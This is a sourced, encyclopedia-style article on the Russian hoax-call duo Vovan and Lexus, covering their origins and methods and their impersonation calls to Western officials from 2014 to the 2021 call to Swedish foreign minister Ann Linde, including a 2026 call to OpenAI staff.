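# Vovan and Lexus: hoax calls to Western officials, from Swedish ministers to OpenAI

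## Who are Vovan and Lexus?

In November 2026 two Russians released a 17-minute recording of a video call with three national security staff of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. The three believed they were talking to Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service. OpenAI does not dispute that the hoax deceived its staff. Biddle (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters* that the company investigated the call and concluded that it came from people with "a history of targeting officials and other companies".

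Vovan and Lexus are the nicknames of Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov. Since 2014 they have made hoax phone and video calls together, posing as someone else and recording the target for publication. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, catalogued hoax calls to national leaders in *Playing Telephone* (2024) and attributed those since 2014 to the pair.

Most of what is public about their lives comes from interviews they gave in March 2016, in which they revealed little. Daniil Turovsky interviewed both men for Meduza's *If you're sliding into totalitarianism, you might as well do it glamorously* (2016). Kuznetsov told him that he was born near Krasnodar, in southern Russia, in 1986 and had a law degree. In 2011 he moved to Moscow to work for a tabloid, which he would not name. Stolyarov said he came from Yekaterinburg, had studied economics, had worked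 on state contracts for commercial firms and then had his own business. Press reports from 2015 give Kuznetsov's surname as Krasnov.

Kuznetsov's tabloid job is the most important of these details, because he learned there to use a false identity to get information as well as laughs. In a profile from the same month, The Moscow Times reported that his prank calls helped him get exclusives out of celebrities, and that he quit after three years, tired of the "same faces, same scandals, same dirt". Both men told the newspaper that they had begun making prank calls more than a decade earlier. A Russian journalism paper, Sukhodolov, Kudlik and Antonova's *Пранк-журналистика как новый жанр в российском информационном пространстве* (2018), reports that Stolyarov started at 13 but Kuznetsov only in 2007, which would be nine years before the profile. The discrepancy is small, and nobody seems to have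 checked either version.

### The Russian prank scene

Russian borrowed the word "prank" from English, where it can mean any practical joke. The linguist Chernova explains in *«Пранк» как речевой жанр развлекательного дискурса и его культурологический аспект* (2016) that the Russian word at first meant a fairly nasty phone call, closer to trolling than to a joke.

Meduza traces the genre to a wrong number in the spring of 1989, when a Moscow student rang the flat of Alexander Bogomolov, a former employee of a computer centre, and asked for a woman called Katya. More and more people began calling him, and the calls went on for twenty years, until he died. The callers taped him, and ten of the calls circulated on a cassette "album" with his phone number on it so that listeners could join in. He changed his number and moved, sometimes to another city, but they found him again through the telephone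 directory and once through the prosecutor's office. According to Meduza, the tape drew dozens of people into prank calling, including Kuznetsov and Stolyarov.

The hobby had a website, prank.ru, by 2004 and got an anthem in 2005. Sukhodolov and colleagues, drawing on fieldwork by the anthropologist Mikhail Alekseevskiy, describe a closed community of young people, mostly male, who used nicknames and hid their contact details. They were secretive because they feared angry victims, and because a victim who found out what the callers wanted might stop reacting, leaving them nothing to record. They often worked in teams, in which one person planned the attack, another did the talking and a third handled the equipment. Stolyarov helped create the community's website, and the community regarded Kuznetsov as the best prankster in Russia.

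They prized a reaction. Chernova, who analysed 250 recorded calls in Russian and English, distinguishes "light" pranks, harmless jokes meant to amuse the person called, from "hard" pranks, which aim to drive that person to rage or hysterics. She finds the hard sort more popular in Russia. The callers' favourite targets were lonely old people who swore colourfully, whom they called "great victims" and rang for years. Sukhodolov and colleagues mention that the pranksters raised money for one elderly woman's operation after tormenting her for years.

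Kuznetsov told Meduza that the community had rules, such as "don't harm, don't be rude to the president, and don't ask about illnesses". When Turovsky asked whether two decades of calls to Bogomolov amounted to harassment, Kuznetsov said they did not and that they had not affected Bogomolov's health.

Russian law also did little to discourage them. Sukhodolov and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Russia had no general penalty for this kind of telephone hooliganism and that no prankster had yet faced a court for it. The law-journal article *Пранк и уголовный закон* (2024) describes how investigators and courts have since applied older offences, such as extortion and hooliganism, selectively and with contradictory results.

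### From Churov to Elton John

By the autumn of 2011, phone pranksters had started to take an interest in politicians. On 26 October, Global Voices (2011) reported the launch of politicprank.ru, a site for phone pranks on politicians. Its first recording purported to feature Vladimir Putin's head of security, but nobody had established whether it was genuine.

Kuznetsov made his name the same year with a call to Vladimir Churov, the head of Russia's Central Election Commission. Posing as Arkady Dvorkovich, a senior official, he told Churov that he was out of a job. Fooling a senior official this way mattered for Kuznetsov's later career, and the accounts agree that Churov believed him for a while. Global Voices' *Russian Phone Prankster Fools Belarus Dictator* (2014) and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Gallows humour* (2024) date the call to 2011, while Meduza dates it to 2012. One account describes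 Dvorkovich as a presidential aide and another as deputy prime minister.

Stolyarov had no known part in that call. Articles that credit "Vovan and Lexus" with calls going back to 2011 count Kuznetsov's solo work as the pair's, though the two say their partnership dates from 2014. Kuznetsov was still making fun of Russian officials in the spring of that year. According to Global Voices, he rang Natalia Poklonskaya, the prosecutor Russia had just installed in annexed Crimea, claimed to speak for the president's office and offered her a racy photo shoot in the magazine *Maxim*.

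Then the targets and purpose of the calls changed. Kuznetsov's earlier calls to the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov had been hard pranks in the old style. He told Meduza that they were meant to provoke a famous person into a negative reaction, and some of the lines he and a fellow prankster used, about Nemtsov's daughters, were vile. In the new calls, the pranksters were polite and tried to keep a politician talking, hoping to hear something the politician would not say in public. Stolyarov told Meduza that the pair's heyday came with "the developments in Ukraine". Sources that disagree about most other things concerning the two men agree on this timing. Sukhodolov and colleagues, whose paper opens by accusing the West of waging information war on Russia, link the rise of political pranks to the conflict in Ukraine and to Western pressure. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project for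 exposing Russian disinformation, also dates the change to 2014, after the annexation of Crimea.

A call to Elton John made them famous abroad. In September 2015 he told journalists that he would like to meet Putin to discuss gay rights in Russia. The pair say they called him the next day, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Comedians Claim Putin's Hoax Call to Elton John* (2015). Kuznetsov told AFP in *Russian prankster claims tricked Elton John with fake Putin call* (2015) that he played Putin and spoke Russian, while his partner interpreted, posing as Putin's press spokesman. This made the impersonation easier, because Elton John probably didn't know what Putin sounds like in conversation and the interpreting gave both callers time to think.

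On 15 September, Elton John thanked Putin on Instagram for phoning him, and the Kremlin denied that the conversation had taken place, as DW reported in *Did Putin really call Sir Elton John?* (2015). The next day, Kuznetsov and Stolyarov told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that they had made the call. They said reaching the singer had been easy, according to The Independent's *Elton John's phone call with 'Vladimir Putin'* (2015). A prime-time television show was to broadcast the audio that evening, according to AP's *Russian pranksters say they called Elton John and impersonated Putin* (2015).

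The pair received a mild rebuke for impersonating the president. Putin's real spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, whom Stolyarov had just impersonated, said Kuznetsov owed Elton John an apology, according to Interfax's *Kremlin spokesman suggests prankster should apologize to Elton John* (2015). On 24 September the real Putin rang the singer and offered to meet him if their schedules allowed. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Putin Calls Elton John, For Real This Time, Offers Meeting* (2015) bases its account of that call on Peskov, who quoted Putin as saying of the pranksters, "They are harmless people", but adding that this did not justify what they had done.

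### How a hoax call runs

Later calls have mostly followed the same order as that one: approach, call, recording, editing, release.

The pair start by looking for ideas in the news. Stolyarov told Meduza that one of their best-known stunts came from reading the top headlines on Yandex, the Russian search engine. They then choose whom to impersonate. By their own account, reported by Sukhodolov and colleagues, they study that person's public speeches and read up on the diplomatic agreements and official positions likely to come up. To reach the target, they may call an office whose number is public and arrange for the target to call them back. Otherwise they work through a chain of contacts, or get an introduction from an intermediary, a real person or office that they have also deceived. The OpenAI call took several weeks to arrange, they said in Vesti.ru's *Вован и Лексус рассказали, как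 разыграли руководство OpenAI* (2026).

Novaya Gazeta Europe describes the pair starting with reasonable remarks, moving to increasingly outlandish ones, and then treating the target's evasive replies as agreement. A target who says "that's interesting" out of politeness hasn't agreed to anything, but the reply can sound like consent when the recording is played back later.

The callers record the calls and publish what they choose. Sometimes they cut parts of the conversation, as Novaya Gazeta Europe notes, and sometimes they publish only extracts. After their call to the former German chancellor Angela Merkel, they posted what they said were excerpts, according to DW's *Russian pranksters posing as Ukraine's ex-leader call Merkel*. Outsiders can't check what is missing unless the target also recorded the call. A clip is therefore decent evidence that the target said the words in it, but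 much weaker evidence of what the target meant.

In the early years the public heard the recordings largely through Russian television and news sites, some of which paid for them. Stolyarov told Meduza that "we don't get paid for pranks", but later in the same interview Kuznetsov said that the news outlet LifeNews had paid "a small honorarium" for an exclusive. They told The Moscow Times that selling recordings and appearing on talk shows for a fee was an ordinary, if irregular, source of income. They also had a YouTube channel until YouTube banned them in March 2022. They moved to Rutube, a Russian equivalent, and they post on Telegram, where EUvsDisinfo counted more than 181,500 subscribers in 2026. The OpenAI recording went up on Rumble, a North American video site where an English-speaking audience could find it easily.

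### Comedians, journalists or propagandists

Kuznetsov does not like the word "prankster". In 2016 he told *Nation* magazine, in remarks quoted by Novaya Gazeta Europe, that "a prank is, after all, a joke" and that he and Stolyarov used the technique for other, more necessary purposes. But he used the word himself that year when he told Meduza about the rules that "we in the prankster community" observe, and Russian state media still call the pair *prankery*. When Turovsky asked whether they saw themselves as independent social activists, Stolyarov said, "Yeah, I guess so."

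Their admirers in Russia prefer the term "prank journalism". Sukhodolov and colleagues define it as a kind of light prank that aims to obtain information the caller often could not get in any other way. They compare the pair's working day, spent following the news and looking for topical subjects, to a reporter's. Dmitry Kiselyov, who heads the state news agency Rossiya Segodnya, has suggested the term "Russian intellectual prank". The comparison with journalism has some merit when a call reveals a fact of public interest. But undercover reporters are still answerable for what they publish, and their readers can expect them not to edit an interview in a way that changes its meaning. Stolyarov told Meduza that he and Kuznetsov could not ethically present themselves as journalists. In *Media prank* (2023), the Russian scholar Vatletsov rejects the label, arguing that such calls are provocation,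 give society no information and serve to turn an audience against the person called.

Western news outlets mostly call them "comedians". Biddle calls them a "comedy duo", and the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) called them "comics" when reporting their call to Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister. The word fits a call offering a prosecutor a photo shoot better than it fits a conversation about arming Ukraine. AFP's *Russia calling?* also uses "comedy duo", but adds that the pair appear to have turned from mischief-makers into a tool of information warfare. EUvsDisinfo objects to "comedians", arguing that it makes political work look harmless.

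Meloni described the call as "Kremlin propaganda" because, she said, programmes belonging to the Kremlin's propaganda apparatus had been the first to relay it. That fairly describes how the recording spread, but it does not show whose idea it was to ring her.

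## Which foreign officials did they deceive between 2014 and 2021?

In October 2014 Kuznetsov got through to an American general by posing as a Ukrainian minister. Over the next seven years he and Stolyarov published recordings of ministers, members of parliament and heads of government. The table covers the main cases except the calls to Swedish foreign ministers such as Ann Linde. Its dates come from press reports at the time, because later summaries often date a call by the year its recording was published, which can be ten months after the call. Where the last column mentions only the recording, the account is based on what the callers published.

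| Target | Call | Made public | Persona | What the target said | Ending and reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin McNeely, US general | October 2014 | 10 October 2014 | Arsen Avakov, Ukrainian interior minister | The US might equip some National Guard units, but not with weapons | Callers' recording only |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkish president | Early 2016 | February 2016 | Ukraine's president and prime minister | He would "never" apologise for shooting down a Russian bomber | A source in his office called it a fake |
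| Adam Schiff, US congressman | 10 April 2017 | Audio in the Western press, February 2018 | Andriy Parubiy, speaker of Ukraine's parliament | He would take alleged photos of Trump to the FBI | His office said it had thought the call probably bogus |
| Boris Johnson, UK foreign secretary | 8 May 2018 | 24 May 2018 | Nikol Pashinyan, Armenian prime minister | Britain would keep up the pressure on Russia | He hung up after 18 minutes; his ministry confirmed the call |
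| Thomas Greminger, OSCE secretary general | By June 2018 | By 13 June 2018 | Pashinyan again | The OSCE would support Armenian reforms | Callers' recording only |
| Zoran Zaev, prime minister of North Macedonia | August 2018, January and April 2019 | 9 July 2019 | Petro Poroshenko, Ukrainian president; Jens Stoltenberg, head of NATO | Details of a Kosovo–Serbia land swap; yes to a €100,000 payment | He apologised but said the callers had altered parts |
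| Juan Guaidó, Venezuelan opposition leader, and Elliott Abrams, US envoy | Early 2019 | March 2019 | Ueli Maurer, Swiss president (to Guaidó) | Guaidó asked for a freeze on Maduro's assets; Abrams dismissed military action | Callers' recordings only |
| Justin Trudeau, Canadian prime minister | January 2020 | November 2020 | Greta Thunberg, climate activist | The world still needs soldiers | He ended it after ten minutes; his office said he had seen through it |
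| Danish parliament's foreign policy committee | By early October 2020 | October 2020 | Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, Belarusian opposition leader | Members kept talking for about 40 minutes | They grew suspicious late; the committee tightened its checks |
| National Endowment for Democracy, US grant-maker | By May 2021 | May 2021 | Tsikhanouskaya and an aide | It supported "many, many groups" | Callers' recording only |

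### The early calls

McNeely directed a task force on European partnerships at US European Command in Germany. Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed separatists and wanted American equipment, so a call from its interior minister was plausible. McNeely told the caller posing as the minister, Avakov, that the Pentagon might equip "four companies and one battalion headquarters" of Ukraine's National Guard, and that some equipment was waiting to clear customs, according to RT's *US General promises help to Ukraine in a prank call* (2014). RT, a Russian state broadcaster, was relaying a report by LifeNews. These details may well have been new, though minor. McNeely refused the caller's requests for lethal weapons or money, saying that weapons needed a decision by the president or Congress and that the Pentagon didn't hand out cash.

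Sixteen months later, RT wrote in a summary of the same call that the general had promised to send arms to the National Guard. According to RT's own first report, he had refused to do so.

By March 2016, the pair claimed to have deceived four presidents, whom they listed for The Moscow Times' *Happy to Be a Weapon*: Nicolae Timofti of Moldova, Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, Petro Poroshenko of Ukraine and Erdoğan. They had posed as the son of Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's deposed president, when speaking to Lukashenko, who was apparently ready to give Yanukovych asylum.

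The Erdoğan call is the most doubtful of the well-known ones. In November 2015 Turkey had shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border. On a 13-minute recording, a man who sounds like Erdoğan tells a caller posing as Poroshenko, through an interpreter, that he will never apologise to Putin for it. He also says he would gladly join an economic and even naval blockade of Crimea, according to RT's *‘Never’: Erdogan ‘tells’ Russian pranksters no chance he would apologize to Russia* (2016). An unnamed source in Erdoğan's office told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that the recording was fake and that nobody could reach the president so easily. Stolyarov replied that he would hand over proof if the source came forward by name.

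*Hi Elton, it's Putin! Russian duo ruffle feathers with prank calls* (2016), an AFP report published by The Express Tribune that March, presented the call as the pair's claim and included the denial. Two years later, another AFP report simply listed Erdoğan among the people they had fooled. Neither report explains the change.

NATO issued a firmer denial. In February 2017 Russian media published a conversation between the false Poroshenko and Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general. His spokeswoman, Oana Lungescu, said that no such call had ever happened, according to Sputnik (2017), another Russian state outlet. The same month the pair released a recording of a call to US senator John McCain, but some listeners thought the voice was too low to be his. The fact-checking site Snopes pointed out that people who can impersonate a caller can presumably also impersonate the person being called.

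That is possible, but targets have confirmed enough other recordings to make wholesale fakery unlikely. In July 2017, the US Energy Department confirmed a 22-minute call in which Energy Secretary Rick Perry discussed pig manure as a power source with a fake Ukrainian prime minister, according to MPR News' *Rick Perry duped by Russian duo* (2017). Press offices also have a motive to deny embarrassing calls, so the Erdoğan and Stoltenberg recordings are best treated as disputed.

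### Adam Schiff and the Trump photographs

In the spring of 2017, Adam Schiff was the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, which was investigating whether Donald Trump's campaign had colluded with Russia. On 10 April, Schiff's assistant put through a long-planned call from a man who said he was Andriy Parubiy. Julia Ioffe describes the call in an article for The Atlantic, which Defense One reprinted as *What Putin Really Wants* (2017).

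Schiff began by warning that "our Russian friends may be listening". The caller then told him that during Trump's 2013 visit to Moscow, the journalist Ksenia Sobchak had introduced Trump to a Russian celebrity, Olga Buzova, who obtained naked pictures of him. The caller said Putin would keep the pictures secret if Trump cancelled the sanctions on Russia. He also claimed that Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser, had met a Russian pop singer in a Brooklyn café and exchanged a password with her. The password came from the title of a well-known Russian comedy film. Kuznetsov told Ioffe that the pair had wanted to give someone who works on intelligence "a completely insane version of events".

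Schiff asked what the material was and whether Putin knew of it. He said he would contact the FBI and that the evidence should go "both to our committee and to the FBI", according to Roll Call's *Schiff Engaged With Russian Prank Callers* (2018). He revealed nothing of substance, but the recording was embarrassing because he listened so seriously to what the callers told him.

It is harder to say whether Schiff believed the callers. His spokesman told Ioffe that the committee had informed law enforcement both before and after the call that it was probably bogus. But his staff followed up twice, according to *Russian pranksters promised Rep. Adam Schiff bogus 'kompromat' on Trump*, The Week's summary of a Daily Mail report. In one of the emails, which the Mail got from the callers, an aide asked how to collect the materials from the Ukrainian embassy. The two accounts are compatible, since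 an investigator can doubt a lead and still follow it up, as the spokesman more or less argued. Still, by arranging a pick-up, the staff did somewhat more than humour the callers.

Sources disagree on when the call took place. The Week puts it in March 2017, Ioffe on 10 April, and some later summaries in 2018. *Russian Pranksters Trick Dem Leader Into Thinking Putin Has Naked Trump Pics*, a partisan article in The Western Journal, quotes the aide's email from the Mail. The email is dated 4 April but refers to the call as already over, so either that date or Ioffe's must be wrong. Ioffe's is better supported, and Fox News' *Schiff apparently pranked by Russian radio hosts who promised naked Trump photos* repeats it. The 2018 date comes from the Mail's release of the audio that February. Ioffe reports that the pair had sent the recording to Kremlin-friendly media straight after the call, so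 Russians could laugh at it long before most Americans heard of it.

### The false Armenian prime minister

The pair began impersonating Nikol Pashinyan just after he became Armenia's prime minister. They spoke first to Alan Duncan, a junior minister at the British Foreign Office, and through him reached Boris Johnson. Ross and Penny's *U.K. Said to Blame Kremlin for Hoax Call on Boris Johnson* dates the conversation with Johnson to 8 May 2018. An AFP report, published by SBS as *Boris Johnson spends 18 minutes on the phone with Russia prank caller*, says it "purportedly" took place the week before the recording's release on 24 May, which would be at least several days later. The Foreign Office confirmed that the recording was genuine.

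Two months earlier, someone had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, and Britain blamed Moscow. Johnson told the caller posing as Pashinyan that he was "almost 100 percent" sure of Russia's guilt, that nobody wanted a new cold war, and that Britain would keep putting pressure on the oligarchs around Putin. He had said all of this in public. He also said that if you throw a stone in Kensington "you'll hit an oligarch", which was more colourful than the official line but revealed no secret.

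DW's *Russian pranksters fool Boris Johnson* (2018) describes how the call ended. After about 15 minutes, the caller claimed that Putin had boasted of his influence over the Labour Party, and that Sobchak had come to London with money for aides of its leader, Jeremy Corbyn. The pranksters had given Sobchak a similar role in the story they told Schiff. Johnson thanked the caller for the "interesting tidbit" and said British intelligence was no doubt listening. The caller then said Poroshenko had survived a poisoning with an antidote called "opohmel", which is Russian for a drink taken to cure a hangover. Johnson tried to pronounce the word, went quiet and hung up.

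The Foreign Office said afterwards that staff "checked it out and knew immediately it was a prank call". The call lasted 18 minutes, so "immediately" can only refer to the check. The prime minister's spokeswoman said the call "shouldn't have happened" and that an investigation was under way. Stolyarov told a Russian newspaper that Johnson was probably the first person they had talked to who was not a fool. Compared with the other targets in these years, Johnson comes across well in the recording.

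On 13 June 2018, Armenpress' *Russian prankster duo once again pretend to be Armenian PM* reported that the pair had also used the persona to reach Thomas Greminger, the head of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which was monitoring the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine. Greminger congratulated the supposed new prime minister and offered help with Armenia's electoral code. Asked who was to blame for the failure of the Minsk agreements, the ceasefire deals for eastern Ukraine, he cited "the lack of political will of the parties", an answer a diplomat could also give at a press conference. Armenpress took the quotations from the Russian state news site Vesti.ru and does not say when the call took place. The persona may have still worked after the British government exposed it, or Greminger may have answered before Johnson's recording came out.

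### Zoran Zaev's dealings with "Poroshenko"

Most of the pair's targets spoke to them once. *Two Russian comedians prank North Macedonia's PM Zaev* (Dimitrievska, 2019) reports that Zaev took three calls over eight months and that the pair put 54 minutes of audio on YouTube on 9 July 2019. North Macedonia was about to join NATO against Russian objections, and Zaev had good reason to cultivate a Ukrainian president who shared his worries about Moscow.

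On the recording, Zaev complained to the fake Poroshenko about a plan to redraw the border between Kosovo and Serbia. He said that ten municipalities in northern Kosovo would go to Serbia and a few in southern Serbia would go to Kosovo, and he suspected that Russia wanted to use the swap as an international precedent. The callers then offered to add NATO head Jens Stoltenberg to the line, and Zaev repeated his fears to an impostor, according to Prishtina Insight's *North Macedonian PM hoaxed*. When "Poroshenko" announced that he had discovered family ties with Alexander the Great, Zaev replied that he had heard this before.

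The most damaging exchange for Zaev concerned the Macedonian Orthodox Church, which wanted recognition as an independent church. "Poroshenko" offered to help with Patriarch Bartholomew, the most senior figure in Orthodox Christianity, and advised paying him €100,000. He said he had paid €150,000 himself, so "it is cheaper for you". Zaev answered, "Excellent, there will be no problem." An AFP report in The Sun (Malaysia), *Russian comedy duo pranks North Macedonia PM*, describes him as "seemingly agreeing to pay a bribe", and the "seemingly" is fair. Zaev told reporters that the callers had made "serious interventions" in parts of the audio that led to false conclusions. According to Sputnik (2019), he said he had spoken in this passage only about his commitment to the church's independence. The callers combined three conversations into one 54-minute file, so they must have cut or joined the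 audio somewhere, but that doesn't show that they changed this exchange.

Zaev also insisted that he had only repeated official positions, and much of the recording is consistent with that. Kosovo's president had made the border talks public in August 2018, the month of the first call, and the Macedonian analyst Dragan Alcinov said that Zaev sounded much the same in private as in public. The details Zaev gave of the swap were more newsworthy, but they may have been wrong. Prishtina Insight notes that northern Kosovo has only four municipalities with Serb majorities. Zaev said he regretted his comment that the Kremlin controlled Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, which was not an official position.

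The callers also asked Zaev to introduce them to Ramush Haradinaj, Kosovo's prime minister, and Zaev promised to send Haradinaj's mobile number over WhatsApp. AFP reports that they tricked Haradinaj in April 2019. They may have used the number from Zaev, although they could have got it elsewhere. According to Global Voices, Zaev also gave them the phone number of a former US assistant secretary.

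The callers are the main source on how close the relationship became, and their account comes through Republika, a news site hostile to Zaev. Republika's *Pranked again* says that Zaev willingly called and texted "Poroshenko" between the recorded conversations. In Republika's *Zaev’s office tried to present the russian prank as a hybrid attack*, the pair say they eventually grew tired of his messages. By the time they published, the real Poroshenko had lost the Ukrainian election, which made the persona much less useful to them.

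Zaev held a press conference on the day of the release, apologised and called himself "a victim of my openness". The opposition leader demanded that he resign, but he refused. On 27 July the government announced a plan against disinformation that included new security rules for official communications.

Soon after the new rules were introduced, people posing as Greta Thunberg and her father spoke to Zaev in a call arranged through one of the country's own diplomatic missions. A government adviser, Marjan Zabrchanec, disclosed the call on 29 November 2019. According to Global Voices' *Greta Thunberg impersonators attempted to dupe Macedonian PM with fake phone call* (2019), he said Zaev had realised during the call that something was wrong. Zabrchanec called it a "hybrid attack", more sophisticated than the earlier one by the Russian pranksters, and attributed it to someone else. Vovan and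 Lexus then released the recording, which showed that they had reached Zaev a second time without his staff recognising them. According to Republika, Zaev discusses Trump, the financier George Soros and the possible settlement of migrants in his country on the recording.

### Venezuela

In early 2019 Juan Guaidó, the speaker of Venezuela's National Assembly, declared himself interim president in opposition to Nicolás Maduro. Vovan and Lexus called him, posing as Ueli Maurer, that year's Swiss president, and told him that Maduro had accounts in a Swiss bank they had invented. They asked him for a formal request to freeze the money, and Guaidó wanted it frozen. His wish to cut Maduro off from funds abroad was already known, so the call revealed little except that he had not checked whether the bank existed.

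In a hoax call, Elliott Abrams, the US special representative for Venezuela, dismissed the idea of American military action there, while the Trump administration was publicly refusing to rule it out. An envoy may well say one thing to reassure a foreign leader and another to put pressure on Maduro, so what Abrams said in private was not necessarily closer to the truth.

### Thunberg, Tsikhanouskaya and the limits of absurdity

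The caller posing as Greta Thunberg reached Justin Trudeau in January 2020, less than two months after North Macedonia had publicly warned about the impersonation. Iran had just shot down a Ukrainian airliner with Canadians on board, and foreign leaders were calling Trudeau with condolences. His replies to the caller were courtesies and standard policy. He said Thunberg's 2019 visit to Montreal had "helped define" that year's Canadian election. When the caller urged him to leave NATO, drop his weapons and pick flowers, he replied that he too dreamed of a world without soldiers, "but we don't live in that world yet".

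She then asked him to introduce her to Terrance and Phillip, and he promised that his team would help before he remembered that they were characters from the cartoon *South Park*. His office told the broadcaster CTV that he had determined the call was fake and "promptly ended it", The Moscow Times reported when the recording appeared in November. He did end it within seconds of remembering, but the call had by then lasted ten minutes.

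In the autumn of 2020, members of the Danish parliament's foreign policy committee held a video meeting with a woman they believed to be Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, who was leading the opposition to Lukashenko after that summer's disputed election in Belarus. They began to suspect she was someone else when she brought up animal brothels in Denmark, but the conversation still lasted at least 40 minutes, according to The Copenhagen Post. Vovan and Lexus admitted responsibility to Frederik Kulager, a journalist at the Danish outlet Zetland, and told him they would publish the video the following Monday.

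The committee had unusually strict secrecy rules. Its meetings were confidential, nobody took notes, and members left their phones outside the room. These rules guarded against leaks by members but not against an impostor recording from the other end. The committee decided to screen future meetings beforehand.

Johnson also became suspicious only when his caller's claims turned ridiculous, and some targets never became suspicious. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the United Nations, assured the pair that she was "closely watching" Russian interference in the elections of Binomo, a country they had invented, according to The Week's *U.K. slams Kremlin over 'childish' prank call*. Zaev did not challenge a remark about Alexander the Great. The callers usually save their silliest material for late in the conversation, so a target who waits for an absurd remark has already given them most of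 what they wanted.

Vovan and Lexus used Tsikhanouskaya's name again to deceive the National Endowment for Democracy, a grant-maker funded by the US government that Russia had banned in 2015. The recording became public in May 2021, although some later accounts date the hoax to July. The endowment's president, Carl Gershman, told the false Tsikhanouskaya and her supposed aide that the endowment supported "many, many groups" and had a very active programme. He also said it was in contact with the chief aide to Alexei Navalny, the imprisoned Russian opposition leader. That spring, someone posing as that aide, Leonid Volkov, was also making video calls to European politicians.

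The endowment publicly funded democracy work in the region, which was why Moscow had banned it. A colleague of Gershman's went further, saying the endowment had helped inspire the protests in Belarus. This was the most useful line in the recording for Lukashenko and for the Kremlin, which had long said that American money was behind such uprisings. The colleague may have been exaggerating, with good reason to play up the endowment's role to someone they believed was the protests' leader.

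## What happened in the calls to Swedish foreign ministers?

On 19 February 2021 Ann Linde, then Sweden's foreign minister, talked to two people who said they were Yulia Navalnaya, the wife of Alexei Navalny, and Leonid Volkov, his chief aide. Vovan and Lexus published a video of the conversation five months later. Two members of the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, then sent Linde written questions. In her answers she gave the date, the personas and who requested the call, so these facts, unusually, do not depend on the callers' account.

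The pair's reputed targets also include Tobias Billström, who was foreign minister from 18 October 2022 to 10 September 2024, according to the Government Offices of Sweden's *Statement on the Russian decision to expel Swedish diplomats and close Consulates-General* (2023). No confirmed date, persona, content or ministry response has been found for a call to him, though one may still have taken place.

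### A request the ministry had reason to expect

Navalny's circle had good reason to contact Linde that month, because Sweden chaired the OSCE that year and she was due in Moscow on 2 February. A few days before the trip, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, raised Navalny's detention with her by phone, according to TASS's *Blinken speaks with Sweden's foreign minister ahead of her visit to Moscow*. Russia then expelled three diplomats from Sweden, Germany and Poland for allegedly joining pro-Navalny demonstrations. The three countries rejected the accusation, as Björn Söder of the nationalist Sweden Democrats noted in a written question, *Borrells besök i Ryssland*.

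Linde was also answering questions about Navalny at home, including three in the Riksdag chamber on 5 February 2021. In a written answer on 10 February, she said that Sweden took a very serious view of the judgment against him and of the arrests of thousands of demonstrators. She spoke to the false Volkov and the false Navalnaya nine days later.

Linde wrote that August in *Svar på fråga 2020/21:3402 av Björn Söder (SD)* (2021) that the callers had initiated the conversation. Her ministry's press service had told the Swedish newspaper Expressen that the call followed "an official request", according to TASS's *Stockholm not to deviate from confrontation course with Moscow, Russian Embassy says*. The Russian embassy in Stockholm objected that Navalny's employees did not represent the Russian authorities and so could not make an official request. The press service probably meant only that someone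 had asked for the call through formal channels. If so, the callers did not call Linde unexpectedly on a private number, and her staff had time to check who they were.

### The date of the call

TASS, the Russian state news agency, dates the call to 29 July 2021. Markus Wiechel, another Sweden Democrat, dates it to 30 July in his written question *Diplomatiska relationer efter rysk busringning* (2021). Both seem to have confused the date of the call with the date the video was released. Sputnik reported that the pair posted the video on their YouTube channel on a Thursday, and 29 July was a Thursday.

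Linde's date is much better supported. Her ministry prepared the call, and she gave 19 February in both of her answers to parliament, the second time in reply to Wiechel himself.

The callers therefore held the recording for more than five months. Linde wrote only that the two people had "later" turned out to be impostors, so it is unclear whether the ministry knew before the video came out. By April, European politicians were publicly reporting calls from a false Volkov, which gave the ministry a reason to review its own call with him.

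### Nord Stream 2

The longest published quotation from Linde concerns Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline that Russia was building under the Baltic Sea to Germany. It comes from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet with an interest in how she sounded, and omits the callers' questions. Linde said that the EU would "never ever have unified position" on halting the pipeline so late in the project, and that an open split would "weaken EU and strengthen Russia". She did not expect a majority for sanctions, because they would hit EU companies. According to Sputnik, she added that most Swedish lawmakers wanted sanctions anyway, and that stopping the project earlier would have been a different matter.

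Sputnik summed this up as saying there would be no sanctions because the bloc would always be split. That is a fair summary of her forecast, but it omits her government's criticism of the pipeline. Two days before the call, the government had told Söder that it was worried about the effect on the EU's common energy policy and on some countries' security of supply, and that it took Ukraine's concerns as a gas transit country particularly seriously. Söder quoted this answer back to Linde in a further question, which the Riksdag published as *Nord Stream 2*.

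Linde was nearly as frank in public. On the day of the call, the government consulted the Riksdag's EU committee about the EU foreign ministers' meeting on 22 February. Linde raised Nord Stream 2 at that meeting, although it was not on the agenda. Two days later, Linde told the Riksdag in a written answer that only one other minister had brought it up, while others had warned that sanctions would affect about 150 European companies. Anyone who read that answer at the time could have worked out that the EU was not going to agree on sanctions.

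The recording revealed little about policy. In it, Linde told people she took for Navalny's allies that a cause her government sympathised with was lost, and she put it more bluntly than she did in parliament. The admission was useful to Russian state media because it came from an EU foreign minister known as a critic of Moscow.

### From civil society to an "extremist organization"

Linde's remarks about support for Russians are harder to judge because the Russian accounts paraphrase them. TASS reported that she talked about assistance to Russian civil society and about EU sanctions, and that she "made it clear that Sweden may support the opposition even more". It did not quote her on either subject.

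In a Facebook post on 2 August, the embassy went further, accusing Linde of speaking openly of Sweden's "preparedness to finance an extremist organization that is banned in our country". Aid to civil society can mean grants to human rights groups or independent media, which is very different from funding Navalny's political network. The embassy may have had some remark of hers in mind, but neither its statement, as TASS reported it, nor TASS's own summary includes an offer from her to fund the network.

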